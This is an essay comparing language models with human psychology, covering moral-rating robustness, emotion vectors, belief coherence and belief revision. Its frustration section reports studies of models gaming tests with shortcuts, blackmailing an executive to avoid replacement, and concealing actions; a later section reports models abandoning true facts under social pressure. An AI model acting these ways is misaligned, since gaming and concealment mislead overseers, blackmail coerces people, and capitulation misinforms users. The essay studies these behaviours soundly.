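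Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, take a more favourable view. They gave four older models a survey about product recommendations on Amazon and applied checks that psychologists use with human respondents, such as whether answers about the same attitude correlate and whether answers about different attitudes can be told apart. The models generally passed, although LLaMA-2 fell short on the first check.

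However, these models don't shop, and each run started with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in view. A network trained to continue text would tend to keep this imaginary shopper's answers consistent. The result is good evidence that the models have learned how people's answers to this kind of survey correlate, but it doesn't show that the models have attitudes to Amazon.

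If a definition of anxiety requires neurons or hormones, no experiment on a language model could find it. Lin's remedy is to redefine the construct for a model, keeping its role in the theory and dropping what only a human could have. Anxiety could become a state that arises from signs of danger and makes a system more cautious across many tasks. Millière and Rathkopf similarly recommend using human abilities as a template to start the search.

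### Changing the words

Researchers can reword a test with or without changing its meaning. If the meaning stays the same, the answers should too, but Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. When the rewording does change the meaning, the answers should change, even if only a letter or two is different.

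*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the second kind. Dillion and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios while keeping most of the wording. Then 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

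In one scenario, a person cuts the beard off a local elder "to shame him". When one letter was changed to make this "to shave him", the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, went from −3.90 to −3.82. People also rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

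One of the four models was CENTAUR, which Marcel Binz and colleagues built in 2025 to behave like a participant in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They say it can predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
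|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

All four models appear to be excellent substitutes for people on the original wording, but not on the reworded scenarios. CENTAUR does about as well on the reworded scenarios as the model it was built from, so training on millions of human responses made little difference here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar text, not to similar meaning.

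The results for the two OpenAI models support this conclusion better than those for Llama and CENTAUR, which changed their ratings by more than half as much as people did. Schröder and colleagues also measured the correlation between ratings before and after the rewording, which was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR. After a correction for the number of comparisons, neither model's correlation differed significantly from that of people. However, a different analysis, which fitted separate lines to the human and model ratings, found a significant difference for both models.

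Some of the new sentences are also very odd. One is about a man who blocks his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens, and human ratings of it averaged −0.06 with a wide spread. People who can't make sense of a sentence may choose the middle of the scale, which would count as a large change from the original rating. But confusion can't explain the ratings in the prisoner example, where the human average crossed to the other side of the scale.

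Binz and colleagues claimed that CENTAUR works for any experiment, so one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, even if rating strange sentences is unlike anything in its training. Unfamiliarity would be a fair excuse for a model with a narrower purpose. In 2025, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also objected that CENTAUR had not faced difficult tests, that it is not constrained by the limits of human cognition, and that it is unclear how anyone would extract a psychological theory from it. The last objection would stand even if CENTAUR predicted people perfectly, because similar behaviour need not come from a similar mechanism.

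### The same average from different behaviour

A model and a group of people can have the same average even when their individual results are spread very differently. Suppose 100 people each work on a puzzle that has no solution. Fifty of them give up after 2 attempts and fifty after 18, so the average is 10. A model then works on the same puzzle in 100 separate conversations. It gives up after 9 attempts in 25 of them, after 10 in 50 and after 11 in 25, so its average is also 10.

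After 5 attempts, half of the people had given up, but the model had not given up in any conversation. The model most often stopped after exactly 10 attempts, which no person did. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 8 attempts for the people and about 0.7 for the model. A teacher who used the model to plan a lesson around this puzzle would misjudge when pupils give up.

Human and model results also come from different kinds of repetition. Running a hundred conversations from the same prompt is more like testing one person a hundred times than testing a hundred people. Researchers can tell the model to play a different person in each conversation, but Schröder and colleagues cite several studies in which models told to do this still failed to reproduce the variety of human answers. Anyone who wants to use a model in place of human participants therefore has to compare the full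 distribution of its answers with the human one.

### A worked case: frustration after repeated failure

Models sometimes appear frustrated or even panicked when they keep failing at a task. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its first program was correct but too slow. After further failures, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for lists in general. A person might cut corners like this out of frustration, which raises the question of whether something similar happened in the model.

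Frustrated people may feel tense and clench their jaws, but a definition of frustration that requires these signs would rule out the model before any test. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) don't require facial expressions, bodily arousal or even conscious feeling. They point out that a group under threat can narrow its attention and decide faster, although it has no single body. They do require an emotion to involve a context-dependent interpretation of the situation and to reorganise how the system processes information.

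*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, uses a less demanding definition. It defines "functional emotions" as behaviour that is modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion and caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. Here, we can define frustration as a state that grows stronger with repeated failure, changes how the system approaches its next attempt, and fades once the obstacle is gone.

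A test needs to rule out two rival explanations. The model may write what people write when they are stuck, without those words affecting what it does next. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes the other explanation, that the model represents the situation it is in, such as having few options left, and continues as its training text usually does in that situation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a researcher who looks for desperation inside the model will find a pattern that partly matches the situation.

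To match conditions, researchers would have people attempt the same impossible tasks while thinking aloud, with the same tests and no guidance about shortcuts. The experiments Anthropic describes involve only the model, so the human side of the comparison rests on general knowledge of how people behave. A frustrated programmer can take a walk or complain to a colleague, while a model in such a test usually has to keep producing text.

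Sofroniew and colleagues varied their materials widely when they looked for emotions in the activations. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, and recorded its activations as it processed them. The pattern for desperation, which they call an emotion vector, is a difference between averages:

v(desperate) = average activations for stories about desperation − average across the stories for all emotions

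They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors respond to meaning, they had a user mention taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. This is some evidence against the general claim that language models respond to similar text rather than similar meaning, at least for a newer model than those Schröder and colleagues tested.

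In the programming task, the "desperate" vector was low at first, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell when the shortcut passed the tests. When Anthropic then steered the model on a set of similar tasks, the "desperate" vector made it cheat more and the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

An experiment on blackmail gave a similar result. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered it the other way.

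These interventions count against the explanation that the model only writes what frustrated people write. When Anthropic reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. The internal pattern can therefore affect behaviour without any frustrated words, and someone who judged the model's state by its tone would miss it.

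Peiris takes the model's composure while cheating as evidence that desperation wasn't the cause, since real desperation should show. This argument seems weak, because desperate people often hide their desperation. But Peiris is right that steering can't easily separate an emotion from a situation. If the pattern for "desperate" overlaps with the pattern for having few options left, adding the first also adds some of the second.

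Peiris also draws on Anthropic's published evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, where desperation again came before cheating on failed tasks. But steering with positive emotions made other destructive actions more likely, and steering with negative emotions made them less likely. The same could be true of people, who may cheat when desperate and become reckless when cheerful. But a theory of functional emotions that allows for both has to predict which emotion will lead to which behaviour.

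Peiris proposes a better test, looking at the order of events inside the model. If features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises, or at the same time, desperation is probably a by-product of the situation. Another test would use episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. If features for concealment are strongly active there while the emotion vectors stay flat, the emotion vectors miss something that matters for the model's behaviour.

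So far, the evidence covers only behaviour and part of a functional role. Failure strengthens the state, the state makes cheating more likely, and success weakens it. Goldenberg and Gross argue that this falls short of an emotion because the model shows no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no lasting shift in motivation. They base this largely on the network's fixed structure.

That reason isn't sufficient, since a fixed network computes its attention from its activations and can attend to different things in different states. Researchers could measure whether attention narrows after repeated failures, and use the length of the chain of thought as a rough measure of how quickly the model decides. Goldenberg and Gross have more support on persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including a fictional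 character's, and they found no lasting emotional state in the activations. They add that the model could still keep track of the Assistant's state by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

There is little reason to claim a shared mechanism. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent region for each human emotion, while the model has a fairly consistent pattern for each emotion concept. Some of the human variation comes from differences between people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one network, but Goldenberg and Gross note that the same emotion also varies from one occasion to the next. A careful description would be that repeated failure puts this model into a state that resembles frustration in some of its causes and effects, but nobody has yet distinguished this state from a representation of being stuck.

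## Belief and contradictory beliefs

Comparing belief in people and language models requires a definition of belief. This is hard to give because philosophers disagree about what a belief is even in people, and some doubt that the word applies to language models at all. Both problems arise when a model contradicts itself, since it may have two conflicting beliefs, one belief that it expressed badly, or no belief.

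### What it takes to believe something

Suppose Maria believes that the museum is closed on Mondays. On one account, something in her head represents this, and the representation guides what she does. On another account, having the belief just means having a stable pattern of dispositions, whatever goes on in her head. For example, she plans her visit for Tuesday, warns a friend who wants to go on Monday, and would be surprised to see a queue outside that day.

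According to a summary in a blog post by the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a person has beliefs if we can predict her behaviour well by treating her as a fairly rational agent who believes what she ought to, given her purposes, information and abilities.

Language models have internal representations that guide what they write, such as the pattern for Texas that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to "Austin". They also represent what other people believe. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes a study in which simple classifiers could detect from a model's activations the beliefs it attributed to different characters in a story. If a character wrongly thinks that the museum is open, the model has to keep track of her mistake to write her lines well. So a representation can guide the output without being the model's own belief.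 To count as the model's belief, it would also have to be the one the model relies on when it isn't writing from someone else's point of view.

Dispositions are easier to check. A model that believes the museum is closed on Mondays should say so when asked, leave Monday out of an itinerary, and correct a user who plans to go then. Sokol and colleagues similarly look at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

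Dennett's account can seem to attribute beliefs too readily. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of someone who says that her watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Nobody concludes that watches have beliefs. Wilder accepts that being predictable isn't enough for a system to have beliefs. The prediction has to rely on a sensible connection between what the system believes, what it is trying to achieve and what it does. It also needs some standard of rationality, because any behaviour fits a strange enough set of beliefs and desires. If Maria turns up at the museum on a Monday, we could always say that she believes it is closed and wants to visit a closed museum.

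### The case against belief in models

Shanahan's paper also contains the best argument for withholding the word "belief". He distinguishes the bare network from the chatbot that developers build around it. If someone asks which country is south of Rwanda, the network computes that "Burundi" is likely to come next. Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network is just as good at predicting that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

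Shanahan sees no category mistake in asking whether a chatbot has beliefs, because a chatbot at least does something. He still answers no for a simple chatbot, arguing that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world. A person who says "Burundi" can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or change her mind after losing an argument.

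Some readers took Shanahan to mean that language models are "just" next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reading and says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He imagines telling a chatbot to go and see whether a pot is full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look, and he regards talk about finding things out by looking as the word's original use. The word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools and a body.

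The argument about the network is the weaker of the two, because the task we train a system to do doesn't determine what it computes to do it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that we could also describe a model as a number cruncher. We prefer to call it a next-token predictor because that explains more of what it does, and still higher-level descriptions can be preferable for the same kind of reason.

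The argument about evidence is stronger, but it applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022. An assistant that searches the web, finds that a museum has changed its hours and rewrites an itinerary meets a good part of Shanahan's condition. Shanahan considered a system that consults Wikipedia and still urged caution, because a person who checks a fact belongs to a community that shares a world. That difference is real, but I think it should lead us to expect such a system to have unusual beliefs rather than none.

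The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), claiming that a model cannot represent truth and so cannot form or revise beliefs. In one of his group's experiments, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but people's justifications referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' reflected patterns in language.

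This is evidence that models justify their ratings differently, but a justification can misdescribe how a system reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but it hadn't. To find out whether a model can form beliefs, we would have to check whether its answers and decisions are consistent with each other.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one belief

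Wilder thinks we can usefully attribute beliefs to a system whose behaviour is coherent enough. Coherence ranges from that of an agent whose response to one situation doesn't help us predict its response to any other, to that of a perfectly rational agent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured where nine models, including GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, fall in this range.

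The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.

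Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They treated z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they used the formula

logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The value of α reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β reflects how much the answer depends on the belief. Because β has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. After fitting the formula on some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new ones, estimated z from one group of answers and predicted the rest.

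This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Scores for the weakest models were much lower. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. The formula also worked when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two areas and tested it on the third.

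A kidney-risk calculator would also pass the kidney test, by comparing a single score with a threshold, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. Unlike the calculator, the models can also judge a Werewolf player and follow a new instruction about when to act. The case for belief rests on this breadth, and it is still limited to single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder didn't give the prompts to human participants, so the scores don't show whether the models are more coherent than people. The scores also don't show whether the models form beliefs by anything like a human process.

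### How people hold contradictory beliefs

People can go for years without noticing that their beliefs conflict. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example of his own in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Even if the street and the railroad were each 20 degrees off, the angle between them would be at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true.

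Lewis says his beliefs were in fragments and different situations called up different fragments, so he didn't at first put all three beliefs together. One fragment contained the direction of the street and another the direction of the railroad, while both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. When he combined them, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

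Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train, and no single mental map would explain both answers.

Fragmentation can also explain why people fail to use what they know. Egan describes a woman who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. He also describes a friend who lost power during a storm, saw the television go dark and went upstairs to check email on a computer, despite knowing that it needed the same electricity.

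If fragmentation causes a contradiction, the same situation should reliably produce the same answer, and considering the conflicting beliefs together should lead to a correction, as it did for Lewis. If the contradiction comes from two characters, other opinions and habits should change along with the answer. A processing error should look more like a slip, in which the output conflicts with information the system is using at that moment.

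### Contradictions in language models

Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Moore and colleagues that reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. Models answered fairly consistently on simple factual topics and less consistently on controversial ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It finds that models' stated beliefs and conditional probabilities are rarely exactly coherent, but they usually need only modest adjustments to become so.

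Smolin and Wilder tested whether models make the same decision when a prompt presents it differently. In one version, the model is told to vote a player out if the chance that he is the werewolf is above 33%. In another, it is told that missing the werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. In a third, it is offered a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if he isn't. If the probability that he is the werewolf is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. Anyone who only wants the best average result should therefore make the same decision in all three versions.

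Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would accept the bet, but the strongest models showed almost none of this. Even the weaker models seem to have had one rough belief and applied a different cut-off to it in each version. Fragmentation isn't a good explanation, because the same estimate of z still helped to predict their answers in all three versions, which it wouldn't have done if they had drawn on unrelated beliefs. People who dislike risk may also apply a different cut-off to the same belief when they bet.

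Some changes in wording shouldn't affect any belief. When changing the labels on two moral cases reverses a model's preference between them, no belief about the cases explains the reversal, and a processing error is more likely.

**Across conversations.** Two users can get opposite answers to the same question because the software draws tokens at random. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without giving a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

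In Lewis's case, different situations called up two stored beliefs. Here, the model worked out an opinion about the player in each conversation, and its reasoning varied by chance. A person who could think through a hard case twice, with no memory of the first attempt, might also reach two conclusions. The conversations still had a lot in common, since answers from one usually helped to predict answers in another.

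If the prompts set up different personas, the better explanation may be that the network is playing two characters. Wilder asks whether we should then regard the network as a platform that runs several agents or as one agent with underlying beliefs. The disagreement would count as a contradiction only on the second view. Lewis could repair his beliefs because the same man walked down Nassau Street and took the train. On either view of the network, nothing brings its two answers together unless someone copies one conversation into the other.

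GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. It isn't strictly a contradiction, because the model fails to state the fact but doesn't deny it. It resembles the case of the woman who recognised Gretl's name but couldn't recall it, because in both cases the information is available for one question and not for another.

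Fragmentation describes this pattern well, but the cause is probably different. Training text mentions Cruise far more often than his mother, and learning to predict her name after his doesn't teach a network to predict his name after hers. When the prompt states the fact, models can usually answer in both directions. A second character wouldn't explain the failure, because every character the network writes draws on the same weights.

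Some contradictions occur within a single answer. In *the persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its chain of thought, the model checked the sum and concluded that it was correct. But it began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect. In the next line, it said the equation was correct and apologised for the confusion, and it ended by stating that the equation was true.

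Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. They suggest that the network expects the Assistant to say "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that this conflicts with its expectation that the Assistant is knowledgeable. They compare the result to the performance of an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

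This contradiction looks like a processing error. Once the reply had begun with "No", the likely continuation was that the equation was incorrect. Writing the equation out again then made the correct answer more likely. A person who typed "No" by mistake would delete it, but a model can't delete a token it has written, so the mistake stays in the reply. Fragmentation doesn't fit, because the situation didn't change and the correct sum was already in the context window. Two characters don't fit well either, because the speaker who makes the correction apologises for the earlier line as its own.

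The trick-question explanation is still a guess, but it is simple to test by asking, "Is it false that 3 + 5 = 8?" The correct answer is now "No". A model that merely tends to start its answers with "No" would get this right, but one that treats the question as a trick should say "Yes".

### Do models have core beliefs?

Changing some beliefs forces us to revise many others. When we learn that a friend has moved house, we update one fact, but if we came to believe that the Earth is flat, we would have to rethink navigation, time zones and astronomy, and stop trusting most of the people who taught us about them. Sokol and colleagues call a belief "core" if giving it up would force this kind of wide revision. Someone can be certain of a belief that isn't core, such as her memory of what she had for breakfast.

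The researchers expected that a system with core beliefs would keep those beliefs even when it couldn't answer an argument against them. To test this, they tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no real evidence for these claims. Some of their messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model only repeats its training data, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticized how it argued.

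They tested eight models in autumn 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had five fresh conversations about each claim. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all of the older models give in, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 even withdrew 2 + 2 = 4 in some conversations. Several newer models resisted these appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but Sokol and colleagues eventually found a way to make every model give in. The newer models typically conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then accepted that they couldn't justify rejecting any particular claim, and finally gave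 up the fact itself.

For each of the five facts, at least one model gave in, but the study doesn't show how easily models gave in on any of them. A model counted as giving in if it did so in even one of five conversations, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave in or how many merely suspended judgment. They also describe the procedure in two ways, saying in the methods section that conversations stopped when the model gave in and in the results that all conversations ran for 20 turns.

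The study also didn't put the same pressure on less important facts. Core beliefs might give way after ten turns and trivial ones after two, which would mean the core beliefs had some protection. An earlier study by Kim and Thorne, which it cites, did compare central and peripheral facts. It found that models sometimes protected the central ones but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

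Sokol and colleagues didn't test people either. Research on human core beliefs suggests that people hold on to them by making excuses or rejecting the argument, and give them up mainly under sustained social pressure or when shown extraordinary evidence. So we would expect most people to say something like "I can't answer that, but the Earth is still round". No model gave an answer like this when it gave in. Still, some people might say that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation, and we wouldn't conclude that they believed it.

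The same doubt applies to the models. One message asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. It replied that there was nothing left to hide behind, "Just you and me", and said that the Earth is flat. The exchange reads like a romance scene, and the network may have been writing a character who would say anything for love. The models were instructed not to treat the claim as hypothetical, but the network could follow that instruction by writing a character who states the claim as fact.

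A better test would check what the model relies on after it has given in. For example, in the same conversation, a user could ask it to write a program that calculates the distance from Santiago to Sydney. If the program treats the Earth as a sphere, the model has changed what it says about the Earth's shape but still relies on the old belief when performing a task.

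## Belief revision: how people and models change their answers

A model that stops saying the Earth is round after an appeal to friendship has clearly changed its answer for a bad reason, but most cases are less clear. A model that drops a correct answer because an expert disagrees may be too easily persuaded, or it may be giving the expert's opinion the right weight. To tell which, we need a standard for how much a piece of information should change someone's beliefs. There are two well-known standards, one for degrees of confidence and one for sets of sentences that a person simply accepts.

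### Two standards for changing one's mind

Bayes' rule deals with confidence. Suppose Maria has to choose between two answers to a quiz question, A and B, and is 70% confident in A. She asks a friend who gets 80% of such questions right and whose mistakes have nothing to do with hers. Her new confidence in A should be

P(A | friend says A) = (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.90

P(A | friend says B) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.37

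The fall is larger than the rise in percentage points, 33 against 20, but the friend's answer carries the same weight in both cases. This is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Maria starts at log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85, and her friend's answer adds or subtracts log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39, which takes her to 2.23 or −0.54. These correspond to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.37. A friend who is right only half the time would add or subtract log(0.50/0.50), which is zero, so Maria should ignore his answer.

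Often people just accept that something is true, without attaching a number to it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of this case in 1985, which philosophers call AGM after their initials. Suppose Maria accepts that the museum is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday. It follows that the museum is closed today. Then she walks past and finds it open. If she simply added this to her other beliefs, they would contradict each other, so she has to give up either the closing day or the date. In AGM, revising a set of beliefs K by a new sentence p takes two steps:

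K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

First she removes just enough from K that it no longer implies "not p". The symbol ÷ stands for this removal. Then she adds p and whatever follows from it. She should keep as much as she can, so she has no reason to stop believing that the museum has a café. The theory doesn't settle whether she should drop her belief about the closing day or the one about the date. That depends on which is more entrenched, meaning which she is less willing to give up. If her phone shows that it is Monday, she will probably drop her belief about the closing day.

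Under AGM, Maria always accepts the new sentence. Bayes' rule is the more useful standard for experiments on advice because she can also use it to work out how much to trust the person who said the sentence.

### How people fall short

People usually revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. People typically put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. By Bayes' rule, it is about 97%.

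People can also keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call perseverance. In 1975, Lee Ross and colleagues had students sort real suicide notes from fake ones and told them how well they had done. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the scores. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs.

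Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight. Unlike motivated reasoning, it doesn't require wanting the belief to be true. For example, someone who has guessed which of two cities is further north can favor evidence for that guess without caring which one it is.

The backfire effect, in which people who read a correction or meet opposing views end up holding their original view more firmly, is more doubtful. Some studies found it, but a 2019 study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, cited in *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), covered 52 issues and 10,100 participants and found essentially no backfire. It is safer to say that people often don't update their beliefs at all, or do so in small steps, which is what *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026)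 concludes from earlier research.

### A model's own answer and an adviser's

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that language models can be either stubborn or easily swayed, depending on what is in the context window. Someone reasoning from human psychology would expect them to be stubborn.

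The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, 2,000 questions about latitudes, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, adjusted to match how often it was right. A second prompt then told the model about an invented adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers had the adviser agree or disagree with the model's first answer, or they blanked out the adviser's answer. The model could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

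The hidden condition has no human equivalent, because an experimenter can't have a person state an answer and then erase her memory of it.

When the adviser's answer was blanked out, Gemma never changed its own answer if that answer was visible, but it changed some answers that were hidden, partly because the software draws tokens at random. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 39% of the time if its own answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden.

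The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below what Bayes' rule recommends.

| Adviser | Own answer hidden | Own answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The top row shows a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. Gemma's confidence rose when it could see its own answer, even though that answer gave it no new information about the city. The bottom left figure shows the opposite problem. An adviser's disagreement lowered the model's confidence far more than it should have. The two errors largely cancelled out when the model could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed. That is the usual situation in a chat, so someone who tested only ordinary chats might conclude that Gemma weighs advice fairly well.

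Kumaran and colleagues also point out that disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence more than agreement raised it. Following Bayes' rule perfectly can produce the same asymmetry, as it did for Maria, so a better measure is how far the model's confidence moved compared with how far it should have. With its own answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement and 1.10 times as far after agreement.

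Even this comparison assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's, although, according to the prompt, the adviser had trained on exactly the same data. Suppose Gemma gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the adviser gets 65 of those right but only 15 of the other 30. The adviser is still right 80% of the time, but Gemma is now right on 65 of the 80 questions where they agree and 5 of the 20 where they disagree. Agreement should raise Gemma's confidence to only 0.81, while disagreement should lower it to 0.25. A model that took shared mistakes into account would react more strongly to disagreement, as Gemma did.

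I don't think shared mistakes explain the whole effect. When Gemma's own answer was hidden and its confidence was below about 0.77, disagreement from an adviser with only 50% accuracy still made it switch more often than not. Shared mistakes can't justify this, because if two systems tend to fail on the same questions and one does no better than chance overall, its disagreement is weak evidence that the other is right.

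Kumaran and colleagues tested simple explanations for the choice-supportive bias, including that the model copies any answer it can see and that text in the context window outweighs what it learned in training. Their results count against both. To test copying, they gave the model the easy task of picking the even number from a pair, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own. To test the second explanation, they used invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, and the bias was about as large.

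The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six other models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The models' confidence was more accurate when their answers were presented as the user's.

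Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. A network that continues text could show the same bias without such a drive, because in human writing a speaker rarely changes an answer they have just given without a reason, while a second speaker may disagree. If this explanation is right, the bias applies to whichever character's lines the network is writing. We could test this by having the network write a conversation between two strangers and checking whether each also sticks to their own answers.

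People show something similar. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, participants first made a two-way judgment about the direction in which a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. Their first judgment pulled their estimates towards it. In 2007, Linda Henkel and Mara Mather found that people's memories favour whichever option they believe they chose, so for people too it matters whose choice it was. (People will even defend a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped.)

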